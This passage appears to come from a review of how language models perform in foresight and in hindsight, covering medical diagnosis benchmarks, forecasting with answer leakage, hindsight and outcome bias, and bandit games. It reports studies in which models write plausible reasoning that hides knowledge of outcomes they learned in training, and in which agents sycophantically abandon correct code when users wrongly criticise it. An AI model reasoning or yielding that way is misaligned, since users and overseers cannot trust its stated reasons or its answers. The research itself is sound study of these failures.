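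A model might also do badly in foresight because it cannot think of the right question, or phrases it badly. To test this, Ling offered it a menu of 103 things to ask about, without showing any results. On 120 of the cases, accuracy after three requests was 31.7% both with and without the menu, compared with 75.0% in hindsight, which counts against this explanation. But on 50 cases that all four models attempted, the menu raised accuracy by between 2 and 12 points and closed more than half of DeepSeek's gap.

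The menu may also have created a new problem, because its prompt, as printed in Ling, lists the facts obtained so far but not the requests already made. The share of requests that returned a fact the model already had rose from 26% to 47%. In one case the model chose a skin examination three times in a row and received nothing each time.

Ling then tested whether missing evidence had caused the wrong diagnoses. In 114 cases, the model was wrong after three requests and had not obtained the fact that ranked first in hindsight. Adding that fact corrected 16.7% of the diagnoses, while adding another unseen fact from the same case corrected 5.3%. So having one more fact or another attempt doesn't fully explain the gain. A later run on 33 cases found a much larger effect after three requests, 39.4% against 3.0%, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

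Even so, most of the 114 diagnoses stayed wrong once the model had the key fact. In 53 of the 114 cases, the model had made the correct diagnosis when given only the opening complaint and that fact. When it received the same fact after the facts it had requested, it was right in only 18 of the 53. Some of this difference is random variation between sessions, but the result suggests that the model sometimes failed to use good evidence as well as failing to find it.

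### Skill at asking and the value of knowing

None of these controls measures how much better a good questioner would have done. Suppose a fault has ten equally likely causes, and each has its own test, which is positive only if that cause is present. With three tests, the best investigator finds the cause 30% of the time and otherwise guesses among the remaining seven, for an overall accuracy of 0.3 + 0.7 × 1/7, or 40%. Someone who reads all ten results and picks the three most useful will always include the positive one, so a diagnosis from those three will always be right. That is 60 percentage points higher, even though the investigator could not have chosen better tests.

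Ling's cases contain facts of this kind. In one, a 50-year-old man had been coughing for two months, and the top-ranked fact was a pathology report describing spherules and endospores, which are almost enough to identify the fungus that causes Valley fever. The model could rank the report first because it had read it. A model that sees the whole case can also choose a diagnosis first and then pick the facts that support it, even if nobody has told it the correct answer.

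The choice of cases also enlarges the gap. Ling left out 130 of the 320 cases because the model could not solve them even when they were complete, and nine more for other reasons. That makes sense for studying failures that do not come from a lack of medical knowledge. In the remaining 181 cases, the model made 133 correct diagnoses in hindsight and 60 in foresight, a difference of 73. If it had done equally well in both conditions on the excluded cases, the gap over all 320 would be 73/320, or about 23 percentage points.

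More seriously, the model sometimes asked for the right fact and did not get it. Ling describes a 22-year-old man with a painful, swollen finger. It had caught in another player's jersey, and he could no longer bend the joint nearest the fingertip, which points to a torn tendon. When the model asked about injuries, the program found no match. When it asked about range of motion, the program returned a note about tenderness that the model already had. When it asked for a blood count, it received a blood pressure reading. The model did not get either fact about the finger and diagnosed an infected joint.

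The program matches requests to facts mainly by the words they share, so it can miss an answer that any patient would have given. In the main group, 41% of requests produced no new information, and an unknown share of those requests were reasonable questions. The menu does not remove this problem, because its items went through the same program.

Changing how a model asks questions gives better evidence about its skill. On 200 cases from another benchmark, EviMed, Ling ran DeepSeek V3.2 with a standard questioning procedure and with a stronger one called REFINE. After 16 turns, accuracy was 23.5% with the standard procedure and 38.0% with REFINE, compared with 53.0% in hindsight, when the model was given the completed case. REFINE closed about half of the gap between the standard procedure and hindsight without access to the completed case. At least that much of the gap was therefore avoidable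 on these cases, and some of the rest may have been too.

Separating skill from information more precisely requires a reference policy, a fixed rule for acting that a model's choices can be scored against. The search for a software fault can provide one. Suppose one of 1,024 successive changes to a program introduced a fault, and an investigator can run any version to see whether the fault is present. Testing the middle version each time halves the remaining possibilities, so the best procedure needs 10 tests. Someone who already knows which change was responsible can prove it with two tests, on the versions just before and just after that change.

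If a model takes 14 tests, it has used 12 more than the person with hindsight. Eight of those are needed because the model doesn't know the answer, and the other four come from poor choices. Every test also gives a true result, which avoids the problem in the jersey example. Ling's medical cases have no comparable rule for choosing the best next question, and Ling acknowledges that the hindsight results don't show what a model could achieve without hindsight.

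### Hindsight in the case description

Even the foresight condition of a medical benchmark can contain hindsight, because the person who wrote up the case usually knew the diagnosis. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) measured this effect in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, using records from MIMIC-IV, a US hospital database. They gave four open models different descriptions of the same 1,053 emergency patients and asked the models to choose among 50 groups of diagnoses.

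The models were right 25.4% of the time when the description used mainly what staff had recorded on arrival, such as the complaint and vital signs, together with the patient's earlier medical history. They were right 39.7% of the time when given a summary of the kind that benchmarks use, which a model writes from the hospital record, and 45.3% of the time when given the history in the discharge summary. A second group of patients showed the same pattern, with gaps of 11 and 18 points.

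Leakage occurs when a model that is supposed to answer without knowing the outcome receives information about it. Benchmark builders usually guard against this by removing texts that name the diagnosis. When Zhu and colleagues deleted diagnostic terms from every description, accuracy fell slightly but the gaps stayed the same. The revealing words included symptoms and synonyms such as "melena", meaning black stools, which point to bleeding in the gut.

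A doctor could legitimately have had some of this information. The database contains no notes of what patients told the emergency doctor on arrival, so Zhu and colleagues treat the gaps as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. For example, a patient may well have reported black stools on arrival, but the records cannot show whether that happened or whether someone included the detail only after learning the diagnosis.

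The effect was smaller when models could order examinations. Six agents scored 7.2 points higher on average when they started from the benchmark summary instead of the arrival record, and 12.5 points higher when they started from the discharge history. Their ranking hardly changed, so such benchmarks may be adequate for comparing systems even if they overstate how well any of them would do at the bedside.

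In Ling's design, both conditions begin with the same complaint, so a revealing complaint would raise both scores. It would probably help more in foresight, where the model has less other evidence, and so make the gap between them look smaller. The case text may therefore bias the gap in the opposite direction from the matching program.

Zhu and colleagues also examined the simulators that invent results for tests nobody performed. Builders often give these simulators the final diagnosis, which could leak into the results. Having the diagnosis made the invented laboratory results at most 1.4 points more informative, and they were never more informative than real ones. General-purpose models used as simulators lost much of the diagnostic information that real results carry.

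A simulator can also affect when a model stops asking questions. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Case Mix and Protocol Constraints in Diagnostic Language Model Conversations*, point out that the stopping point depends on the model, on what the simulator returns and on the rules of the exchange. An overall benchmark score combines the effects of all three. A model that keeps asking may be indecisive, or it may have been told that the information it wanted was unavailable.

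### Correct diagnoses and unsafe decisions

Besides making a diagnosis, a doctor has to order tests, start treatment and decide when a patient can go home. A model could do these badly and still name the right disease at the end. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed 300 cases in stages and had AI systems make decisions at each stage using only the evidence available by then. Raters with clinical backgrounds scored the potential harm of every decision in a sample of these runs, and senior physicians settled the large disagreements.

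Among the runs on hospital cases that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one earlier decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. The figure was 76.2% on cases from MIMIC-IV and 39.6% on a public set of teaching cases. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran only on the hospital cases, reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of them, and 35.2% of those runs included a potentially harmful decision. The most common failure was leaving out an urgent action.

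These percentages depend partly on how many decisions each case requires. Roughly a quarter of the decisions on hospital cases carried moderate or severe potential harm. At that rate, four independent decisions would include at least one of these 68% of the time. The teaching cases had an average of 2.7 stages, the hospital cases 4.8 and the MIMIC-IV cases 5.8, and their rates of unsafe runs rank in the same order. The rate per decision is therefore a better guide to how well a system decides.

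The raters also had hindsight, because they knew each patient's final diagnosis. They were told to judge each decision on the evidence available at the time, but knowing the diagnosis can still make an omitted test look more negligent than it was, much as a patient's death made the same bypass operation look like a worse decision. Agreement about harm was also poor. When ten raters scored the same 50 errors, it was 0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The audit is good evidence that a correct diagnosis can hide questionable decisions, but weaker evidence of how often this happens.

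Chen and colleagues also tested how the systems responded to feedback after 150 of these errors. Telling a system only that its decision was unacceptable and that it should reconsider fixed 24.8% of the errors by the next stage. A correction that stated the problem, the right action and the reason fixed 73.6%. The systems could usually act on a good explanation, but they seldom found the error when told only that there was one.

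After an error was fixed, systems sometimes made a new, unrelated unsafe decision within two stages. This happened after 30.2% of the full corrections and 19.7% of the bare rejections. Chen and colleagues suspect that systems sometimes kept following a correction after new evidence had made it outdated. Claims unsupported by the current evidence made up 21% of the new unsafe problems after a full correction, compared with 13% after a bare rejection.

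### A system that chooses its own tests

AI systems have also done well before a case is complete. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a study in which an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians. But the researchers supplied the patient's history, so the model did not have to decide what to ask.

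Microsoft's MAI-DxO had to decide what evidence to request as it worked through simulated cases. The evaluation also estimated what its tests would cost. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports on the results, which appeared in *Science* in October 2026.

The Korean journalist 박 (2026) compares the diagnostic tool MAI-DxO with doctors in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time. General physicians were right on 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On cases from US emergency departments, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

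MAI-DxO adds a procedure to an ordinary language model. Several simulated doctors each propose a diagnosis, then debate and check one another's proposals before the system settles on an answer. The system also weighs what each test is likely to reveal against its cost. According to 박, its estimated cost of diagnosis was a half or a third that of existing systems.

These steps address weaknesses that appear in the other studies. Asking for several diagnoses makes the list more likely to include the right one. Estimating a test's value in advance discourages requests that would not change the diagnosis. In *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases* (2026), the physician Yusuf Yeşil argues that the procedure raises accuracy but that the underlying models still account for most of the performance.

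This is strong evidence that systems built on language models can investigate a case. It also supports the lesson of REFINE, that a low foresight score may reflect the procedure around a model as much as the model itself. Ling's model asked one question at a time through a program that compared words, while MAI-DxO had a panel to plan its questions.

But the result does not show that the gap between hindsight and foresight has closed, because a system can beat doctors while doing much worse than it could with the best evidence in the file. The doctors were also generalists, and 박 notes TechCrunch's objection that specialists or teams would normally handle such difficult cases.

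The simulator may also have helped. In the 2025 version of Microsoft's benchmark, as Zhu and colleagues describe it, the model answering requests had the full case file, including the diagnosis, and made up results consistent with the file for tests that were not in it. They tried a similar arrangement on 175 cases of diseases for which laboratory tests usually settle the diagnosis. With simulated results, one agent's top five diagnoses included the right one 8 percentage points more often than with the patients' real results. The simulator tended to replace unusual results with ones typical of the disease, which may have made the cases easier.

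That analysis was exploratory and used a much weaker agent, so it can't be used to estimate the effect on MAI-DxO. The physicians in Microsoft's study also worked through simulated cases, so any such help would affect the 83% figure more than it would affect the difference between the system and the doctors. To measure the gap directly, Microsoft would have to run MAI-DxO on the same cases with the complete file, and again with only the facts it ranked highest after reading that file.

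## Forecasting and judging when the outcome is already known

Forecasting is a good test of how well a model judges in advance, as long as the model has no access to the outcome. Unlike a diagnosis, where the patient already has the disease when the model starts asking questions, a forecast concerns something that has not happened yet, so no case file can contain the answer.

### Scoring a forecast

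Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result. The result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose a model gives an event a 70% chance:

- If the event happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09.
- If it does not happen, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

Lower scores are better. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 on every question, so a forecaster with a higher average would have done better by doing the same.

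A single score depends partly on luck, but over many questions the best strategy is to state the true probability. If an event has probability *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term comes from uncertainty the forecaster cannot remove, and the second is the penalty for getting the probability wrong.

This penalty depends only on the size of the error, but errors of the same size can affect decisions very differently. In the database example, a model that put the risk of failure at 5% when it was 20% would lose only 0.15² = 0.0225 points on average. It would lose just as much by saying 60% when the risk was 75%. Only the first error changes the company's choice, because 5% and 20% lie on opposite sides of the 9% threshold for staging the move.

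### How the answer leaks into the test

Forecasting questions can take months to resolve, so researchers often test models on questions whose answers are already known. The model may then remember the answer rather than predict it. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *HINDCAST*, give the example of the 2022 football World Cup. A model asked today who will win it names Argentina with near certainty, because its training data include reports of the final.

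*WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) shows how much memory can contribute to forecasting accuracy. Without a search tool, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 69.2% of the paper's 120 test questions correctly. Its accuracy was only 52.7% on the questions that opened after its training data ended. Together, these figures imply that it answered about 83% of the earlier questions correctly.

Search tools can also leak answers, even when they filter results by date. In *ForecastGym* (2026), three search services with their date filters on revealed the answers to 43%, 60% and 92% of 60 settled questions. Forecasts scored 0.224 when they used search results saved while the questions were still open, and 0.080 when they used later results from the service that leaked the most answers. A page with an old date can contain later updates, much as the medical histories that Zhu and colleagues examined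 could contain details added after the diagnosis.

One remedy is to ask only about events whose outcomes are still undecided, so that the answers cannot leak. But researchers then have to wait for the results, and by that time newer models have often replaced the ones they tested. The web also changes in the meantime, so a later model cannot attempt the same questions with the same information.

The other remedy is to save the information available on a given date and let the model search only that. Researchers can then score forecasts immediately and repeat the test exactly. However, the archive contains only what somebody chose to save. A newer model may also have learned the outcomes in training, so the questions still have to be more recent than the model's training data.

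### Telling a model to forget

An easier approach is to tell the model to ignore what it learned about the outcome. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* by telling nine models to use only information from before January 2023. They used 477 questions from Metaculus, a website where people compete at forecasting. Of these, 201 had resolved before any of the models' training data ended, so every model had probably been trained on the answers. The other 276 resolved after all the training data ended.

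The instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier scores between the two groups of questions. If it had worked fully, the models would have scored about the same on both. The remaining gap averaged 0.064 points for the six ordinary models and 0.086 for the three models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Leakage was worst on politics questions, where the instruction closed 33% of the gap, compared with 91% on business questions. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events, such as elections, is harder to suppress.

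To check whether the later questions were simply harder, the researchers compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell within DeepSeek-V3.2's training period but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. On questions that neither model could have seen, DeepSeek did slightly worse, at 0.23 against 0.21. Difficulty alone cannot explain that reversal, although the comparison covers only two models.

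Asking the models to write out their reasoning hardly helped. Li and colleagues found no references to anything after the cutoff in more than 98% of the reasoning they checked. The models trained to reason made the fewest such references but still had the largest gaps.

Later knowledge can influence which facts a model selects. A model that has learned that a president withdrew from an election could argue for a withdrawal using only the president's age and polls from before the cutoff, and a reader would find nothing wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning encourages models to write acceptable reasoning for an answer they already have. The researchers can tell from their scores that the hidden knowledge had an effect, but not how it entered the forecast.

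### What evidence adds once the leaks are closed

Earlier studies found that search improves forecasts, but some of that improvement may have come from models reading about the outcome. Ye and colleagues tested search with a frozen archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments. The questions came from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract's price is roughly the traders' estimate of the event's probability.

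The cutoff for each of the 216 markets was the day before trading closed. Each model made one forecast from memory. In a separate run, it searched the archive in up to three rounds, noting after each what evidence it still needed. The database excluded anything written after the cutoff, so the test did not rely on the models to ignore later information. All nine models were also older than the markets.

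Search improved the Brier score of eight of the nine models. The open model Qwen3-32B improved the most in relative terms, from 0.234 to 0.179. Search helped when people on Reddit had already discussed what would decide the event, but it made forecasts worse when they had only speculated.

The researchers' choice of markets probably exaggerates the benefit. Most Polymarket questions get little attention on Reddit, so the researchers kept only markets for which an automated check found strong evidence in the archive. The check was given the outcome and scored how well the posts supported it. Real forecasters don't know the outcome, so they can't limit themselves to questions where the available evidence points the right way.

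A forecast can also be right for bad reasons, so Chi and colleagues scored the answer, the sources, and the events the model predicted would matter. After each question resolved, another AI agent collected the evidence and built a diagram of the events that had led to the outcome. The researchers then measured how many of the five most important events the forecasting model had included.

| What the model could use | Correct answers | Key events identified |
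|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 58.7% | not measured |
| Search up to the forecast date | 68.8% | not measured |
| The same search, plus a diagram of causes | 64.4% | 9.8% |
| Search up to the day before resolution, plus a diagram | 74.7% | 14.4% |
| The live web, plus a diagram | 88.8% | 10.5% |

These averages cover six models and exclude questions the models might have remembered. Asking for a diagram of causes did not improve the answers. With access to the live web, a model could often look up the result. It was right almost nine times out of ten but identified only about one in ten key events.

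Correct forecasts included more of the key events than incorrect ones and cited more relevant sources. This suggests that good forecasts rest partly on sound reasoning, though easier questions could produce the same pattern. The low percentages are harder to interpret, because an event counted only if the model described it in similar words and dated it to within a week. Some key events may also have happened after the forecast date, so the model would have had to predict them too. Missing an event that became important only in hindsight is not necessarily a reasoning error.

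### How well models forecast now

*ForecastGym* recently compared AI models with a prediction market, using search results saved while the questions were open. The table gives each model's score on its last forecast before the question resolved.

| Forecaster | Brier score with search | Brier score from memory | Correct side of 50%, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.208 | 0.266 | 65.3% |
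| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.217 | 0.260 | 64.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.218 | 0.300 | 62.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.220 | 0.258 | 66.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.244 | 0.279 | 59.7% |
| Market price | 0.176 | n/a | 71.9% |

When forecasting from memory, every model did worse than someone who always says 50%. With search, all five beat the 50% forecast, but none matched the market. GPT-6.1 Sol came out after the questions had resolved, so it could have learned some answers in training, but its poor score from memory gives no sign that it did. Across all forecast dates, the models trailed the market by 0.018 to 0.046 points. Li and colleagues measured leakage of at least 0.064 points, which would have been enough to put every model ahead of the market.

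Systems that combine many forecasts do better. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several agents search the news independently and each give a probability. A supervising agent looks up the points on which they disagree and produces a combined forecast. A final statistical step moves that forecast further from 50%, because the researchers found that models' forecasts are too cautious and may be 60% when the evidence justifies 85%.

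This system reportedly did as well as superforecasters on ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of forecasting questions. Superforecasters are people who consistently predict better than the average of a crowd. On 1,610 harder questions from active prediction markets, the system was slightly less accurate than the market price. But the average of its forecast and the market price was more accurate than the price alone, so the system had found information that traders missed or underweighted.

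*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) summarises less favourable research from 2025, in which expert forecasters beat the leading models on ForecastBench. The two accounts are compatible, because a single model lacks the repeated searches and corrections of Bridgewater's system. The review also cites a study in which models were overconfident on 300 market questions. Moving all those forecasts further from 50% would have made them worse, so the right correction depends on the model and the questions.

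Models forecast well when they can search for recent evidence and when a system combines several attempts. On ForecastBench, such a system matched the best human forecasters in 2025. Prices in active markets are a harder standard, and the individual models in *ForecastGym* did not match their accuracy in 2026.

That standard matters for trading, where a trader can profit only from information that the price does not already reflect. In a backtest, a model trades at past prices, and even a small leak can produce an impressive profit. Suppose each contract costs 50 cents and pays a dollar if the event happens, and the model has no such information. In live trading, it would break even before fees. If leaks reveal the outcome of one contract in ten, it makes 50 cents on each of those and breaks even on the rest. The backtest then shows an average profit of 5 cents per 50-cent contract, a 10%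 return that would disappear in live trading.

For this reason, Alur and colleagues also ran their system on markets that were still open. They describe the system as highly competitive with the market price in a modest sample. This supports the accuracy they found on past questions, but accuracy doesn't guarantee a profit, which also depends on fees and on how much someone can buy before the price moves.

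### Learning from resolved outcomes

Once an event resolves, its outcome can also be used for training. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions built from news articles. For each question, the model received only articles published before the forecast date and wrote four separate forecasts with reasoning. Training then raised the probability of the forecasts that scored better than the average of the four.

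Rewarding forecasts based on outcomes can reinforce lucky guesses, but the choice of score limits this problem. Turtel and colleagues used the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. Suppose an event has a 20% chance, and one forecast says 20% while another says 10%. When the event doesn't happen, which is 80% of the time, the 10% forecast scores better by ln(0.9/0.8), or about 0.12. When it does happen, the 20% forecast scores better by ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.69. Although the accurate forecast usually scores worse, its average score is higher by 0.2 × 0.69 − 0.8 × 0.12, or about 0.04, so training on enough questions favours it.

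On 293 Metaculus questions from after the training period, the model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179. The untrained Qwen3-235B, which has seven times as many parameters, scored 0.211. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the original 32-billion-parameter model gave only 0.239, so the gain did not come from averaging out random variation. The trained model's probabilities also matched the actual frequencies of events more closely, with the average gap falling from 22 percentage points to 10.

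The reward depended only on the final probability. Training also changed the reasoning, but only in ways that improved the forecasts, and nothing in the procedure checked whether the reasons were true. The results therefore show that training on outcomes can improve a model's forecasts, but they don't show whether its explanations improved too.

Explanations written after the event can also help with later forecasts. In *ForecastCompass* (Chang, Du and colleagues, 2026), a model forecasts an event, then analyses the same question again using evidence from after the outcome was known. The system compares the two analyses, records general lessons, such as which signals the model had overrated, and retrieves them when a similar question comes up. For app rankings, a useful lesson might be to look at an app's recent movement in the charts instead of its total downloads.

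Both models tested made more accurate forecasts on two sets of questions when they used these lessons from past outcomes, and the lessons worked better when the system revised them every week. This is evidence that explaining and deciding are not completely separate, because analyzing past outcomes improved later choices. But the system drew its lessons from many questions and had to filter out explanations that applied to only one event.

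The analyses written after the event were also far from perfect. In one set of results, a model's average Brier score was 0.150 in advance and 0.109 with the later evidence, although one might expect that evidence to bring the score close to zero. Chang and colleagues warn that looking back can make a model overconfident, and they do not treat its performance in hindsight as an upper limit.

### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

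People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. In a classic 1975 study of this hindsight bias by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, people who had learned an outcome gave it a higher probability when they tried to judge the situation as it had looked beforehand. *Postdiction* gives the example of President Nixon's surprise visit to China, after which people overestimated how well they had predicted the restoration of relations between the two countries.

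Hindsight bias affects how likely an outcome seems to have been, and outcome bias affects how people judge the decision that led to it. The two often occur together, because a disaster that seems predictable makes the person who failed to prevent it seem careless. But the students in Baron and Hershey's study showed outcome bias even though they knew the odds, so it doesn't require misjudging the probability.

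Both biases are common among professionals. *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a review that counted more than 800 articles on hindsight bias, in fields including law, finance and accident investigation. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias in acute unplanned medical care* found both biases in doctors who judged emergency cases. The paper suggests that the biases may be stronger in real investigations than in its short written cases, because a full record gives reviewers more places to find signs of the bad outcome.

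Early tests found similar biases in language models. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, ran 30,000 tests of 30 biases, including hindsight bias, on 20 models. Each test gave a model two versions of a management decision that differed only in the detail meant to trigger the bias. Every bias appeared in at least some models. The models are now old, so the study is mainly useful as a record of how widespread these biases were.

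A medical study that included GPT-4 found a much larger effect. According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence exhibits human like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, the AI judged a treatment inappropriate in 85% of cases when the patient did badly and in none when the patient did well. PsyPost calls this hindsight bias, but it is outcome bias because the AI was judging the treatment. A bad result may be some evidence against a decision, but it could hardly justify a change from 0% to 85%.

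Newer models gave different results on a more careful test of hindsight bias. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. In separate sessions, a model did one of the following:

- It estimated how likely an outcome was without knowing what happened.
- It learned that the outcome had occurred, and then reconstructed the prediction it would have made from the situation alone, with an instruction to set the outcome aside.
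- It made the same reconstruction without that instruction.

The shift is the reconstructed probability minus the original forecast, averaged over both outcomes. If a model forecast two outcomes at 60% and 30% and later reconstructed those forecasts as 66% and 34%, the shift would be (6 + 4)/2, or 5 percentage points. Hindsight bias like that seen in people would make the shift positive.

In four model settings, models told to set the outcome aside rated it slightly less likely than they had in their own earlier forecasts. The average shift was −1.9 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash with little reasoning and −4.0 points with more. The table gives the upper limit of Jhang's estimate for each setting and the effect of leaving out the instruction.

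| Model | Upper limit of the shift (points) | Change without the instruction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −1.23 | none confirmed |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1.84 | +3.93 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | −0.29 | none confirmed |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | −2.42 | +0.85 |

One possible explanation is that the models overcorrect when told to ignore something. The larger change for Claude Sonnet 5.5 fits this idea, since removing the instruction moved its estimates back up. But Jhang had planned to test for positive shifts and treats the negative ones as descriptive. The situations also came from a public dataset that the models may have seen, and the question was worded differently in the forecast and the reconstruction. All the effects in the table were smaller than the 5-point minimum that Jhang had set in advance for an effect to matter.

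The answer format can matter more than the instruction. Jhang also asked for five weighted estimates instead of one. For Gemini with more reasoning, this changed the average shift from −4.0 points to +0.5. When OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b was told that an outcome had occurred and simply asked how likely it was, the five-estimate format made its answers about 10 points less accurate.

These results seem to conflict with *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, where the models could not put aside what they knew. This may be because Jhang put the outcome in the prompt, where a model could identify it and adjust for it, whereas the models tested by Li and colleagues had learned it in training, mixed in with everything else. Jhang also measured a change in stated probabilities, while Li and colleagues measured an advantage in accuracy, so neither study refutes the other.

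Models are also sometimes swayed by information they are given. Jhang cites a 2026 study in which Misaki Matsuura and colleagues examined how later data affect models' judgments of clinical timelines and found shifts consistent with hindsight bias. A patient's record contains many details that hint at the outcome, so it may be harder to set aside than a single sentence stating what happened.

### How a fluent post-mortem can misjudge a decision

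Unlike the situations in Jhang's test, a post-mortem involves judging somebody's decision, and that judgment can be wrong even if every fact in the post-mortem is true. Suppose moves like the company's fail 5% of the time, and that 60% of the failed moves had no rehearsal, compared with 50% of the successful ones. Without a rehearsal, the risk of failure is (0.05 × 0.60)/(0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.50), or 5.9%. That is still below the 9% at which the staged move becomes the better choice, so the weekend move was a sound decision even though it turned out badly.

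A model that knows only that the move failed can still write a persuasive account that blames the lack of a rehearsal. Readers can confirm from the logs that there was none, and can easily see how one could have exposed the fault. But the account leaves out how often moves succeed without a rehearsal. Successful moves rarely get a post-mortem, so the file usually lacks the comparison needed to correct the verdict.

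Small errors in reconstructing the risk matter most when the true risk is close to the threshold. A model will judge a good decision to be bad if it reconstructs a 5.9% risk as 10%, and will excuse a bad decision if it reconstructs an 11% risk as 7%, an error in the direction that Jhang found. Both accounts could be equally well written, so checking the prose for errors would not reveal the problem, just as checking the models' reasoning did not reveal leaked knowledge in the forecasting test.

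Telling the model to ignore the outcome may not help. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, studied a similar problem with race and gender. They had two models make decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without these details. They then gave each model the details and asked it to answer as if it didn't know them. This instruction reduced some of the differences between groups, but it moved GPT-4.1's individual decisions further from those it made without the details, raising the average distance from 3.85 to 9.24 in log-odds.

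Their solution was to let the model ask a fresh copy of itself the question, with the sensitive details removed. They did not test this with outcomes, but doing so would be simple. A company could give a fresh session only the documents that existed on Friday, ask it to assess the risk and choose the better plan, and compare its answer with the post-mortem. The documents would have to be originals, since a later summary could reveal the result.

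An even simpler safeguard is to record the model's judgment before the result is known. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) tested this with user criticism in place of a known result. Before reading a user's reply, an agent wrote down its main claims, the evidence for each and how confident it was. On one benchmark, five Gemini models abandoned or broke correct code in 9% to 28% of cases when users wrongly criticised it, but in at most 0.23% of cases when they had written the record first. Writing the same record after reading the criticism gave very little of this benefit.

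In a small test with 20 professional reports, the method greatly reduced mistaken changes by the four weaker models, but the strongest model made slightly more of them than before. A complaint also differs from an outcome in that it pressures the model to agree. Still, if the model had recorded on Friday that the risk was 6% and named its evidence, anyone claiming in the post-mortem that the failure was obvious would have to explain what that estimate had missed.

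## Stated reasons compared with the actions that follow

Hindsight can't explain a knowing-doing gap, because the model writes its reasons before it acts, when there is no result to know.

Researchers can measure the gap between stated reasons and actions only in tasks where the reasons imply one particular action. The clearest cases come from a simple gambling game.

### Choosing between buttons

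In a multi-armed bandit problem, a player chooses repeatedly among several buttons. Each gives a random reward around a fixed average that the player does not know. Every press earns a reward and gives information about that button, so the player has to balance the greedy choice, which is the button with the best average so far, against trying others that might be better.

The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, scores each button by its average payout so far plus a bonus that shrinks with each press. It chooses any unpressed buttons first. In the worked examples in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025), the bonus after *n* presses is √(1/*n*). Suppose a player has pressed the blue button 16 times for an average of 0.6, and the green button 4 times for an average of 0.5. Blue scores 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85 and green scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, so the rule chooses green.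 If green keeps averaging 0.5, its score falls to 0.83 after five more presses and the rule switches to blue.

Schmied and colleagues had Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, play 64 of these games for 50 presses each. Before each press, the model wrote out the rule and calculated the scores. Its calculation identified the right button 87% of the time. But after a correct calculation, it pressed that button only 21% of the time and made the greedy choice 58% of the time. The paper's introduction gives the greedy share as 64%, but the results section, which defines the measure, gives 58%.

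In this test, the greedy choice is the highest-scoring button among those the model has already pressed. Once the model has pressed every button, this is also the rule's choice. The 58% must therefore come from moments when the rule's choice was a new button and the model pressed one it had already pressed.

Other results in the paper support this reading. In games with ten buttons, the models with 9 and 27 billion parameters tried only 65% of the buttons on average, and few new ones after the first ten presses. When the researchers made sure every button was pressed at the start, the largest model did almost as well as UCB, so it could act on its numbers once it had some for every button. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, tended to repeat earlier actions. If its history contained many repeats of one action, it chose that action again up to 96% of the time, even when the action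 earned low rewards.

But a greedy choice is not always a bad decision. Trying 20 buttons once each takes 20 of the 50 presses, and in games of that size the two larger models lost less than UCB did. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the short games. The researchers had also told the model to use UCB, so a correct calculation shows that it could follow the method, but not that it judged the method to be best. The test is good evidence that the model did not act on its own calculation, and weaker evidence that this made its decisions worse.

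Smaller models often fail earlier, at the calculation. *PaperGuide* (2026), a study of small models that read research papers, includes a similar test with three buttons. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct identified the right button at 13.7% of steps. When it did, it pressed that button 41.6% of the time, not much better than the 33% expected by chance.

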